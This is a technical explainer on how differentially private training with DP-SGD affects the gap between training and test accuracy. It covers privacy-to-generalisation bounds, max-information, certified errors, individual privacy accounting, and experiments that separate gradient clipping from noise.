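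Fitting wrong labels seems to do more harm in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report that test accuracy peaked well before the end of training. When they removed the examples that their method flagged as mislabelled and trained again, test accuracy rose from 90.6% to 98.1% with 20% random errors and from 72.1% to 89.1% with human errors. The difference probably arises because a pretrained model is already accurate after an epoch or two, so further fitting can reduce its accuracy more. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's networks were still learning useful features while they fitted the random labels.

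Even a benign fit can leave a sizable gap between training and test accuracy. If the labels of new examples also contain errors, even the best possible classifier is wrong at some rate q. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a model with 100% training accuracy then has a gap of at least q, however large its training set. For example, if q is 10%, the gap is at least 10 percentage points.

### Why the gap is wide with few examples per class

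The few-shot gaps arise even with correct labels, because a handful of examples is too few to identify the features that define a class. For example, a training set might contain five cats and five dogs, with 768 irrelevant features that are each on or off at random in every image. The probability that a given feature matches all ten labels, by being on for every cat and off for every dog or the reverse, is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. On average, 1.5 of the 768 features will match perfectly by chance, and nothing in the training set distinguishes them from features that really separate cats from dogs. With 20 images, the expected number falls to about 0.0015. However, a last layer can also combine features, and with no more than 768 examples in general position, some combination fits any labels.

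More shots rule out more of these accidental matches, which helps explain why the non-private gap in Tobaben and colleagues' results narrows as shots increase.

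## Does the privacy guarantee itself force a small gap?

A strict enough privacy guarantee forces training and test accuracy to be close, whatever the model and data. At ε = 1, the guarantee rules out the widest gaps that non-private few-shot fine-tuning produces. At ε = 8, it rules out very little, although the measured gaps are often small there too.

### Replacing one training example

The argument compares two training runs. In the first, a developer trains a model on n independent examples from the same source, one of which is a photograph z. In the second, the developer replaces z with a fresh example z′ and keeps the other examples. The second model was not trained on z, so z serves as a test example for it. Averaged over all the random choices, the probability that the first model classifies z correctly is the expected training accuracy, and the same probability for the second model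 is the expected test accuracy.

For a fixed pair of datasets, let K be the set of all models that classify z correctly, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second runs produce a model in K. The datasets differ in one record, so differential privacy limits a − b. The largest such difference over all possible sets of models is the total variation distance between the two runs. It is 0 if both runs produce every model with the same probability, and 1 if no model could come from both. The expected generalisation gap is the average of a − b, so it cannot exceed the largest total variation distance over all pairs of neighbouring datasets.

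This argument applies to networks of any size, even when the labels are random. Zhang and colleagues' networks reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where test accuracy is about 10%. If the total variation distance is at most 0.11, average training accuracy on such labels cannot exceed about 21%.

### From a privacy budget to a gap

To turn (ε, δ) into a total variation distance, apply the definition of differential privacy twice, once to the models in K and once, with the two runs swapped, to the models outside it:

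a ≤ e^ε · b + δ

1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a) + δ

Adding the two lines and collecting terms gives

a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang et al., 2022) proved this bound and showed that no better conversion from (ε, δ) to total variation distance exists. A cruder bound, e^ε − 1 + δ, is useless above about ε = 0.7, where it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap.

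DP-SGD usually satisfies a sharper bound because its noise is Gaussian. Suppose that telling two neighbouring datasets apart from the trained model is exactly as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The two bell curves cross at μ/2, and the total variation distance between them is

2Φ(μ/2) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. The parameter μ also fixes the privacy budget, through

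δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

This description is exact for DP-SGD if every step uses the whole training set, with μ = √T / σ. It is approximate when DP-SGD takes many steps on small random batches. Kulynych and colleagues use this kind of Gaussian accounting to compute the privacy budgets of their runs.

The table gives the largest expected gap that each bound allows, in percentage points. The Gaussian columns use δ = 0.00001.

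| ε | Any private procedure | μ | Gaussian mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.14 | 6 |
| 1 | 46 | 0.27 | 11 |
| 2 | 76 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 4 | 96 | 0.92 | 36 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 1.67 | 60 |

The two bounds differ so much because ε is determined by rare outcomes. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets. For a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.67, the privacy loss averages about 1.4 and exceeds 8 in only about one run in 28,000. Total variation distance depends on typical runs, where the privacy loss is far below ε.

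Strictly, the replacement argument needs a replace-one guarantee. If the developer removes z without replacing it, the same bound holds with the add/remove ε, but the test accuracy then refers to a model trained on n − 1 examples. Losing one example rarely matters unless it was the only one of its class.

For ten shots of SVHN, or 100 images, Tobaben and colleagues' δ of 1/n is 0.01, and the Gaussian bound on the gap is 21 points at ε = 1 and 78 points at ε = 8. The non-private gap in this setting was about 69 points. The guarantee alone must therefore remove most of the gap at ε = 1, but need not reduce it at all at ε = 8.

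Even at ε = 1, the guarantee does not fully explain the small gap. With 500 shots on CIFAR-100, it allows a gap of up to 11 points, but the non-private gap was only 9 points and the private gap was close to zero.

### A private procedure that memorises

A private procedure can have the large gap that the bounds allow at ε = 8, as the following example shows. Suppose that every example is labeled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss, and that the inputs are so varied that a new example almost never repeats an old one. The procedure outputs a table with a label for every possible input. For an input that appears exactly once in the training set, it enters the true label with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2)/2 and the wrong one otherwise. For every other input, it chooses the label by tossing a fair coin.

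Replacing one training example affects at most two entries of the table, the one for the old input and the one for the new. If the inputs differ, the probability of any label in either entry changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). If only the label changes, the probabilities in a single entry change by a factor of at most e^ε. The procedure is therefore ε-differentially private under replace-one, with δ = 0. Test accuracy is 50% because there is nothing to learn, but training accuracy is about 70% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 8.

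The table has memorised nearly its whole training set at ε = 8, and the gap does not depend on the number of examples, so a fixed ε does not make the gap vanish as the dataset grows. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) derives a similar condition from a general analysis. Changing all n records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(nε), and the resulting bound shrinks to zero only if ε falls as n rises.

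This example shows that an (8, δ)-privacy guarantee doesn't by itself force a small gap, although nobody would train a classifier this way and DP-SGD spreads its privacy budget very differently. Any explanation of small gaps at ε = 8 must therefore also rely on some other property of DP-SGD or on a property of the data.

### Gaps in other quantities

The replacement argument works for any score between 0 and 1 that depends on one example and the model. Kulynych and colleagues use "distributional generalisation" to mean that every such score has nearly the same average on training examples as on new ones. The score could record whether the model still classifies a photograph correctly after someone adds random noise to it, or it could count only examples from one group of people. They prove that the bound holds for accuracy within any group, however small, that has at least one member in the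 training set.

They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are a small group that models often misclassify. As they raised ε, the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst-performing group widened, as the theory suggests. But some of their ε values were as high as 10¹⁵, and the bound already allows any gap at much smaller values, so the results match the theory only in the direction of the change.

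The gap can also be small without a formal privacy guarantee. In another experiment, Kulynych and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. Without added noise, the gap between training and test accuracy on altered images was about 30 points. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients reduced it to less than 10 points, even though the gradients were not clipped and the training had no privacy guarantee.

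### From the average run to a single run

The bounds so far apply to the gap averaged over many training sets and runs, but a developer usually has one model, and its gap can be much larger than the average. For example, a procedure might be equally likely to produce a model that gets every training example right or one that gets every training example wrong, with test accuracy always at 50%. The average gap is zero, but training and test accuracy differ by 50 points in every run.

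Differential privacy does exclude this behaviour when ε is small, but proving it takes more work. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily et al., 2016) showed that if n is at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε², the probability that the gap exceeds a constant multiple of ε is at most a constant multiple of δ. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung et al., 2020) later refined such results.

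The stronger statement has a looser bound. A proof following Bassily and colleagues' strategy shows that the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is at most 4τ if the total variation distance is at most τ and n is at least 2/τ². For a Gaussian mechanism with τ = 0.107, the value that gives the 11 points in the table, this requires only 176 examples, but the bound rises to 43 points.

### Max-information

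Another route to single-run bounds measures how much a model reveals about its whole training set at once. Dwork and colleagues (2015) introduced the measure, called max-information, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Let A(S) be the model trained on dataset S, and let S′ be a second dataset of the same size, drawn independently from the same source. The max-information is the smallest number κ such that, for every set O of model–dataset pairs,

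Pr[(A(S), S) ∈ O] ≤ e^κ · Pr[(A(S), S′) ∈ O] + β.

The left side pairs a model with its own training set, and the right side pairs the same model with a dataset it has never seen. The comparison may fail with a small probability β. If κ is small, a coincidence that is very unlikely between a model and a fresh dataset is also unlikely between a model and its training data.

Overfitting is a coincidence of this kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model's accuracy on n fresh examples exceeds its true accuracy by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The probability of the same gap on the model's own training set is therefore at most e^(κ − 2nt²) + β. The first term becomes small once t is somewhat larger than √(κ/(2n)). For example, a max-information of 0.02 per training example allows a gap of about 10 points.

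What remains is to bound κ for a private procedure. Dwork and colleagues did so for δ = 0, with a leading term of nε²/2. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, reduced this to nε²/8 and extended the result to δ > 0. With β₀ = β − nδ > 0, their bound is

κ ≤ nε²/8 + ε · √((n/2) · log(1/β₀)) + (nδ/β₀) · c,

where c grows roughly as e^(2ε). They also show that κ is at most nε. If n is large and δ is negligible, the first term dominates and the permitted gap is about √(ε²/16), or ε/4. That is 25 points at ε = 1, which is better than the 46 points that the replacement argument gives for an arbitrary private procedure. At ε = 4 it is already 100 points.

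The condition that β must exceed nδ is severe. Lampert and colleagues prove that no finite bound exists when β is smaller than nδ, using a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen training record with probability nδ and otherwise publishes nothing. Each record is exposed with probability δ, so the procedure is (0, δ)-private. But any record it publishes is in the training set and would almost never appear in a fresh dataset. As the number of values a record can take increases, a chance match becomes less likely and κ grows without limit.

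Common choices of δ are too large to satisfy this condition with a small β. De and colleagues trained on 45,000 images with δ = 0.00001, so β would have to exceed 0.45, and the bound on the gap could fail almost half the time. With δ = 1/n, as in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments, β would have to exceed 1, so the theorem gives no bound on the gap.

DP-SGD avoids the problem because it also satisfies Rényi differential privacy, which bounds a kind of average of the probability ratio between neighbouring datasets. One Rényi guarantee implies an (ε, δ) guarantee for every δ, with ε growing as δ shrinks. Lampert and colleagues use the Rényi guarantee to derive a bound on κ that works for any β above zero. For DP-SGD that passes over the data only once, their bound is tighter and grows roughly as n/σ². In that setting, the noise multiplier σ keeps the permitted gap small, and adding data at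 the same σ does not help.

### Certified errors

Lampert and colleagues used these results to compute an upper limit on the test error of particular networks without using test data. They use the PAC-Bayes framework, which bounds the average error of models drawn from a distribution ρ. The bound depends on how far ρ is from a prior distribution π, which normally has to be chosen before seeing the training data. For a large network, a prior chosen this way is usually so far from any good model that the bound exceeds 100%.

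Their method instead trains the prior on the same data with DP-SGD and pays for this by adding κ to the bound. With probability at least 1 − γ,

kl(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL(ρ ‖ π) + κ + log(4√n / γ)) / n.

KL measures how far ρ is from π, and kl is the same measure for two biased coins that come up "error" at the training and test rates. If the developer uses the privately trained prior as the final model, KL(ρ ‖ π) is zero and κ is nearly all that remains. For the network trained on MNIST, κ was 1,224 and n was 60,000, so the right-hand side was about 0.02. With a training error of 16.4%, the largest test error compatible with this value is 24.8%.

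The table gives the results for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, averaged over three runs. The certificates hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Weights | Training error | Certified test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 16.4% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,946 | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 million | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | 78.2% | 84.8% |

The certified gap is between 5 and 9 points in every row, and it does not grow steadily with the number of weights. The largest network has over 200 times as many weights as training images, and could presumably fit any labels. The certificates for the two larger CIFAR-10 networks were vacuous when the prior was chosen independently of the data. Continuing to train from the private prior without privacy lowered the largest network's certified error to 75.7%.

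These are real guarantees for overparameterised networks, but the networks are poor classifiers. The certified error on CIFAR-10 is 84.8%, only slightly better than the 90% error of random guessing. The noise multipliers were between 10 and 100, much higher than the σ = 4 in Abadi and colleagues' example. Lampert and colleagues say such bounds are necessarily conservative, since they must hold for every possible data distribution, and warn against treating them as a guide for practitioners.

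At the privacy budgets where private models are most useful, the theoretical bounds allow much larger gaps than those measured. De and colleagues note that differential privacy prevents overfitting when ε is small, but that the best bounds they know of, including Jung and colleagues', are vacuous for their networks at ε = 8. Across the series of techniques they added, the widest gap between training and test accuracy was 3.5 points, while the Gaussian bound above allows 60.

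### Why typical examples have more protection

Part of the shortfall arises because the standard privacy calculation assumes the worst case, in which every example's gradient has the full length C in every step. Once the model classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example's gradient is often shorter than C, so the same noise hides it better.

*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) uses this observation to compute a separate ε for each training example. The method records the length of each example's gradient a few times per epoch, caps it at C, computes the privacy loss of each step from the capped length, and adds up the losses. The table shows the spread of the resulting ε values at δ = 0.00001 for networks trained from random weights.

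| Dataset | Lowest tenth below | Median | Average | Highest tenth above | Share at the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.68 | about 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 6.73 | 5.94 | 7.82 | about 35% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the loss falls faster on easy tasks, which shortens the gradients sooner. If so, pretraining should have a similar effect, since a pretrained model starts with useful features. They fine-tuned one network pretrained on ImageNet to predict gender from photographs of faces, and its individual values ranged from 0.1 to 4.5. They did not compare it with the same network trained from random weights, so the experiment does not show how much pretraining affected these values.

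Yu and colleagues treat the sequence of intermediate models from one run as fixed when they calculate their numbers, whereas ordinary differential privacy also accounts for the other paths that training could have taken. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *Gradients Look Alike*. They proved that an example's privacy loss can be bounded using a kind of average of the per-step losses over the models that training is likely to reach, whereas the standard analysis assumes the worst possible model at every step. The average gives more weight to larger losses, and estimating it requires several training runs.

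Thudi and colleagues trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using DP-SGD at a nominal ε of 10. They found that many examples had stronger privacy guarantees than the standard analysis gives, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Most of the improvement came in the second half of training, and in the first few steps their bound can be worse than the standard one. An example's guarantee also depends on the other records in the dataset.

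The stronger the guarantee for an example, the less the model's chance of getting it right can depend on having trained on it. So in principle, we could replace the worst-case bound on the gap with an average of individual bounds. If we accept Yu and colleagues' values, the Gaussian formula gives a bound of about 5 points for the median MNIST digit. For the median CIFAR-10 image it gives 53 points, compared with 59 for an image at the worst case. About a third of CIFAR-10 images are at the worst case, and they alone could contribute 20 points to the gap.

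Individual accounting also tightens the guarantee least for the examples that an ordinary model would memorise, which are the source of its gap. Under private training, these examples tend to keep a high loss and large gradients to the end. Yu and colleagues found that an example's ε rose with the logarithm of its final training loss, with a correlation above 0.9 on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, was 44% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. Thudi and colleagues also found weaker guarantees for misclassified examples. The strongest individual guarantees go to examples that the model would probably get right anyway, and at ε = 8 the formal limits still allow plenty of memorisation of the others.

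## What do gradient clipping and noise do to the fit?

Clipping alone slows a model's fit to unusual examples but doesn't prevent a perfect fit. Noise has a stronger effect because it can hide what is peculiar to one example while preserving what many examples share. A model trained with noise can still come close to a perfect fit if training goes on long enough.

### Clipping slows the fit without preventing it

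When a model fits the training data perfectly, each example's gradient is zero or close to it, and clipping doesn't change gradients that small. So if a model would stay at a perfect fit in ordinary training, it would also stay there with clipping.

A small example shows what clipping does change. Nine data points have the value 0 and one has the value 10. A model with a single weight w predicts w for all of them, and its loss on each point is half the squared error. Without clipping, w settles at the average, 1. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the size of the outlier's gradient from nearly 10 to 1, and w settles at 0.11. The outlier loses most of its influence because the model cannot fit it without fitting the other nine points worse.

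If we add a second weight v that affects only the prediction for the odd point, making it w + v, the model can fit all ten points with w = 0 and v = 10. It reaches this solution with or without clipping. At a learning rate of 0.1 on the summed gradient, v comes within 0.1 of its final value after about 50 steps without clipping and about 150 with it. Overparameterised models resemble the two-weight case because they have spare weights for fitting unusual points.

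The same holds for a last layer with two classes. Clipping shortens example i's gradient, −(1 − pᵢ)yᵢxᵢ, without turning it. If some boundary separates the training set, the argument that ordinary gradients cannot cancel out therefore carries over:

length of the average clipped gradient ≥ m · average of min(1 − pᵢ, C/‖xᵢ‖).

The right side approaches zero only if every pᵢ approaches 1, so clipping creates no new point short of a perfect fit where training would settle. The model still memorises a wrong label, but more slowly, because clipping shrinks that example's gradient. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the gradient from the cat labelled "dog" ended up as large as those from all the others combined. If each photograph's features have length 28, which is typical for 768 coordinates of size 1, clipping at C = 1 makes the cat's gradient 28 times smaller, equal to the combined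 gradients of only about 36 of the others.

*Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon, 2020) examined whether clipping protects a model against wrong labels. According to *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024), it found that clipping the gradients of the weights is not enough. In a linear model, this clipping is equivalent to changing the loss, and outliers still influence the gradient under the changed loss. A loss that is robust to wrong labels would shrink the gradient toward zero for an example the model gets badly wrong, whereas clipping keeps the gradient's norm at C.

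Clipping can also move a model away from weights where ordinary training would stop. Large gradients sometimes cancel, as they do at w = 1 in the one-weight example, but clipping shortens long gradients more than short ones, so they may no longer cancel. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, make this point about a method that estimates slopes by shifting all the weights slightly in a random direction and its opposite, then comparing the two losses. They fine-tuned language models with this method, clipping each example's contribution but adding no privacy noise. On SNLI, a task similar to MNLI, clipping raised test accuracy from 80.9% to almost 83%, although it also raised the training and test loss. They attribute the gain to clipping reducing the influence of examples that are hard to fit.

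But training accuracy also rose, and Gollapudi and colleagues found no difference in generalisation between models trained with and without clipping. They also found that the effect was specific to their slope-estimating method. DP-SGD clips ordinary gradients, so it may not produce the same gain in accuracy.

### How the clipping norm trades bias for variance

Clipping can change the direction the weights move. Suppose nine examples have a gradient of −1 along some weight and a tenth has a gradient of 19. Their average is 1. Clipping each gradient at C = 1 reduces the 19 to 1, so the average becomes −0.8 and the weight moves the opposite way.

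Such reversals happen only when the gradients are spread asymmetrically around their average. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) shows that clipping does not harm DP-SGD when the spread is symmetric. The gradients of image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 looked roughly symmetric, and a clipping norm of about 1 worked well for them. Other kinds of networks may have less symmetric gradients.

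De and colleagues describe choosing the clipping threshold C as a trade-off between bias and variance. They divide the whole update by C, so the noise has the same size whatever C is. If C is very large, no gradient exceeds it and the average update points in the true direction, but the gradients divided by C are tiny compared with the noise. If C is small, the gradients are larger relative to the noise, but their average may point in a different direction. Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, lowering it further changes nothing, because every gradient then has length 1 after the division.

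Some researchers have reported near-optimal results over a wide range of clipping norms, provided that C was small enough and the learning rate was adjusted to it. This suggests that reducing the noise may matter more than avoiding the bias from clipping. But a clipping norm can also be too small. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), which describes private training for the SwiftKey keyboard, measured the effect of clipping alone by removing the noise. Clipping norms below 0.001 harmed training, while norms above 0.1 brought little improvement and would have required more noise. The developers chose 0.01.

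### Why noise hides individuals but not shared patterns

An example takes part in about qT of the T training steps. Each time, its clipped gradient adds at most C to the summed gradient. If that gradient always has its full length and always points the same way, the example contributes qTC along its own direction over the whole run. The noise along this direction is the sum of T independent draws with standard deviation σC, so its standard deviation is σC√T. The ratio of signal to noise is

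qTC / (σC√T) = q√T / σ.

The clipping norm cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio. The learning rate and batch size also cancel out, because they scale the signal and the noise in the weight updates equally.

Now consider a pattern that appears in all n training examples, such as the features that separate cats from dogs. If each example's clipped gradient has an average component of aC along the pattern's direction, the contributions add up to n · a · qTC. The noise is no larger than before, so the ratio is na times as large:

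na · q√T / σ.

For n = 50,000, q = 0.08 (an average batch of 4,000), σ = 4 and T = 2,500, the ratio for one example is 0.08 × 50 / 4 = 1. A pattern with a = 0.01, to which each example contributes a hundredth of the maximum, has a ratio of 500. The noise barely affects this pattern, but it is as large as the most the model could have learned from a single example.

A ratio of 1 still allows some memorisation. Suppose an example's label is chosen by a coin toss and the rest of the training data leave its score exactly on the boundary between two classes. The example's own signal shifts the score towards that label by one standard deviation of the noise, so the model predicts the label with probability Φ(1), or 84%, instead of 50%.

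The advantage of shared patterns depends on having many examples. With 100 examples and a = 0.01, na is 1, so the pattern stands out no better than a single example at full strength. This helps explain why Tobaben and colleagues' private models learned so little from SVHN with ten images per class, or 100 in total.

The ratio is also close to μ, the parameter that sets the Gaussian bound on the gap. When every step uses the whole training set, q is 1 and the two are equal. For many steps on small random batches, *Dynamic Differential-Privacy Preserving SGD* (2021) derives a limit which, at constant noise, becomes

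μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Such formulas are based on a central limit theorem for DP-SGD, which is the subject of *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so μ is close to q√T/σ. In the example above, μ is 1.02, which corresponds to ε of about 4.5 at δ = 0.00001. At σ = 0.7, μ is 1.8 times q√T/σ, because an example's contribution can then stand out from the noise in a single step.

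The calculation leaves out several things. An example's gradient shrinks as the model fits the example and changes direction as the weights change, so its actual signal is usually weaker than qTC. Gradients from other examples can strengthen or weaken the signal in the same direction. Training also pulls the weights back towards lower loss, which erases part of the earlier noise and signal. A pattern may stand out from the noise and still be useless for new data if many training examples share it only by chance.

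van der Veen, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy*, tested the contrast between individual and shared patterns directly. They generated random images for 1,000 imaginary users, ten for each user, and gave each user a random label. They then marked some images with a bright patch in one corner and labelled them all as class 1. When the marked images all belonged to one user, an ordinary network learned the pattern and a network with user-level privacy did not. Spreading the same number of marked images over many users was not enough for the private network to learn the pattern, but it could do so when there were more of them.

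### What noise costs on a curved loss

The effect of the noise on training loss is easiest to calculate for a quadratic loss. Along one direction, let the average training loss be λw²/2, where w is the distance from the best value and λ is the curvature. With s = σC/B for the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient, one noisy step without clipping is

w′ = w − η(λw + sξ).

Each step shrinks w by the factor 1 − ηλ and adds fresh noise of variance η²s². The variance V of w stops changing when V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s², which gives

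V = ηs² / (λ(2 − ηλ)).

The average excess loss is λV/2. When ηλ is small, this is about ηs²/4, or η(σC/B)²/4.

The result does not depend on the curvature, because a steeper direction keeps the weight closer to the minimum but the same error raises the loss more there. In a flat direction, where λ = 0, the weight drifts further from its starting point over time without raising the training loss. Noise in a slightly curved direction also adds little loss if training ends before about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is how long the weight takes to settle.

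With σ = 4, C = 1, B = 4,000 and a learning rate of 2, s is 0.001 and each settled direction adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the training loss. A thousand such directions add a negligible 0.0005, but a million add 0.5, about the cross-entropy of a model that gives each correct label a probability of 61%.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, apply the same reasoning to one step of training a real network. Noise raises the expected loss by η²s²/2 times the sum of the curvatures over all directions, known as the trace of the Hessian. When they trained an image transformer on CIFAR-100 from random weights, this sum rose within five epochs and stayed high for a long time. During fine-tuning it fell quickly, so the noise did much less harm. (A later section takes up why pretrained models have so few curved directions.)

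The quadratic also shows how a private run can fail to reach a perfect fit even when one is possible. In a linear model with squared error, suppose one example has a feature of size 1 that no other example shares, and fitting that example requires moving the feature's weight from 0 to 1. Since the loss is an average over n = 50,000 examples, the curvature along this feature is only 1/50,000. After 2,500 steps, the weight has moved by 0.095 on average, and noise has displaced it by about 0.1. The ratio of the two is about 1, as before.

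If training continued until the weight settled, the weight would average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the model would fit the example fairly well despite the noise. But settling takes about 75,000 steps, which would raise μ to 5.6 and ε to roughly 40. This agrees with Khatri's long private run, which ended in a complete fit. The next section covers how much the limit on steps explains the small gaps in practice.

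Noise along such a feature adds error to the training example that has it and almost none to new examples that lack it, so it can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy without improving test accuracy.

Unlike the curvature of a quadratic loss, the curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as a classifier becomes confident, so noise raises the loss less near a perfect fit. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse DP-SGD with this loss on a two-layer network. Their upper bound on training loss has one part that vanishes with more steps and another that grows with the noise and does not vanish. They interpret the second part as a floor that prevents a perfect fit, but an upper bound cannot establish a floor because the actual loss might be lower.

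Their experiments on artificial data give more direct evidence. Each training example combined a signal common to its class with its own random noise. Without private training, the weights became about equally aligned with the common signals and the individual noise. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, alignment with the individual noise fell far below alignment with the common signals and became negative.

### Comparison with familiar regularisers

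Weight decay also suppresses individual features much more than shared ones. It pulls every weight towards zero with a force proportional to the weight's size. If a weight's best value without decay is 1, the curvature is λ and the strength of the decay is α, the weight settles at λ/(λ + α). With α = 0.001, a shared feature with curvature 0.1 keeps 99% of its weight, while an individual feature with curvature 1/50,000 keeps only 2%.

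But weight decay does this by moving the resting point, and on a quadratic loss noise doesn't change the average resting point. They also have opposite effects in flat directions, where weight decay shrinks the weights, while the noise in the example above displaces each by about 0.1 over 2,500 steps. Across the 11,648 weights of the ResNet-50's FiLM adapters, the total displacement would have length 11.

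Weight decay is not a substitute for the noise in DP-SGD, and adding it may or may not help. De and colleagues found that it did not help their private image networks, but they mention another group that found it useful when privately training the language model BERT.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any one of them. Like DP-SGD, it adds randomness to every step. But dropout's randomness affects the weights only through the examples' gradients, so it fades once the model fits the examples regardless of which units are off, while DP-SGD's noise stays the same size however well the model fits. After training, the developer switches all the units back on, but the noise from DP-SGD remains in the finished weights.

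Langevin sampling comes closest in form. It adds Gaussian noise to gradient descent so that, after a long run, the weights are a random draw from a distribution with density proportional to e^(−L/τ). This distribution favours low loss, and does so more strongly at a lower temperature τ. Noisy gradient descent with small steps has τ = ηs²/2, so each curved direction adds τ/2 to the loss on average, as in the calculation above.

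In that example τ is 10⁻⁶. Bayesian sampling on the same 50,000 examples, with the loss as the negative log-likelihood, would use τ = 1/n, twenty times higher. The noise is therefore too weak to stop a fully settled model from fitting its training data closely.

However, a private run usually ends long before the weights reach this distribution. If the loss is completely flat in some directions, the distribution doesn't exist, because nothing keeps the weights from drifting along them. Clipping also breaks the comparison, because the average clipped gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss, and random batches add their own noise.

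### Experiments that separate clipping from noise

Bu and colleagues made the most complete comparison, training models with plain SGD, with clipping only, with noise only and with both. They tested image transformers and the language model GPT-2, both when training from random weights and when fine-tuning. Clipping alone barely changed how fast the loss fell. Noise slowed training with or without clipping, and slowed it much more when training from random weights than when fine-tuning.

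*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) also finds that noise slows fine-tuning. It compares clipping alone with full DP-SGD for the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SST-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Validation loss was higher with noise at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400 in all four clipping settings tested (norms of 0.1, 1 and 10, and an automatic method). The differences were largest at step 50 or 100 and narrowed later. The experiment does not establish whether noise or clipping causes the differences that remain at the end of training.

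Noor and colleagues measured memorisation more directly. They gave their fine-tuned models the text before each planted email address or phone number and checked whether the output contained the planted item. The training set contained different numbers of copies of each item, up to 50. The table lists the smallest of these numbers at which a model reproduced at least half of the items, along with accuracy on MNLI.

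| Model | Copies needed, non-private | Copies needed, clipping only | MNLI accuracy, non-private | MNLI accuracy, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | over 50 | over 50 | 54.1% | 63.9% |

Clipping delayed memorisation in LLaMA and Gemma-2 but did not prevent it. With clipping, LLaMA reproduced almost none of the items that appeared 10 times, 39% of those that appeared 20 times and all that appeared 50 times. Gemma-3 reproduced more of the items that appeared 50 times with clipping (83%) than without it (62%). When noise was added at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts to make the models reproduce an item succeeded, and drawing ten random outputs for each item did not help. A more persistent attack might still succeed.

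The ratio above may explain why even 50 copies were not enough. With batches of 64 from about 83,000 examples and three epochs, q√T is about 0.048, so the ratio for 50 copies is at most 2.4/σ.

The noise also caused the loss of accuracy in these experiments. Clipping alone left MNLI accuracy about the same or raised it, but adding noise lowered it by 12 to 33 points. This seems to conflict with Bu and colleagues, who list clipping as the main cause of lost performance in private fine-tuning and noise as the main cause in private pretraining. Noor and colleagues' small batches may explain the difference, because s = σC/B is large when B is 64. Their optimiser, AdamW, also rescales its steps, which largely undoes any uniform shrinking of the gradients and makes clipping look less harmful.

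Noise without clipping has been studied less. In *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) trained a 25-million-parameter image network on ImageNet from random weights, with Gaussian noise and no clipping, to explain why DP-SGD does worse with large batches when σ/B is held constant. Ordinary SGD also tends to do worse with large batches. Researchers usually attribute this to a form of implicit regularisation, in which the randomness of small batches steers training towards solutions that work better on new data.

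Small batches kept their advantage when Sander and colleagues trained without clipping, so the effect does not depend on clipping. They kept σ/B at 0.0006 and trained for 72,000 steps in every run. At this setting, the noise in each step has a typical length of 3, which was longer than the batch gradient throughout training in the run they checked. The regularisation that comes from random batches therefore survives strong added noise.

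This does not contradict De and colleagues' finding that private training improves with larger batches. They fixed the privacy budget, so larger batches reduced the noise in the average gradient, while Sander and colleagues held that noise constant.

The experiment only partly reproduces DP-SGD because it omits clipping, and so has no privacy guarantee. The gradients grew during training, whereas DP-SGD would have capped them at C, so the signal was stronger relative to the noise than in a private run. Sander and colleagues also show mathematically that noise can strengthen the implicit regularisation of a very simple network, but in that analysis the noise fades as the loss falls. DP-SGD would lose its privacy guarantee if its noise faded in this way.

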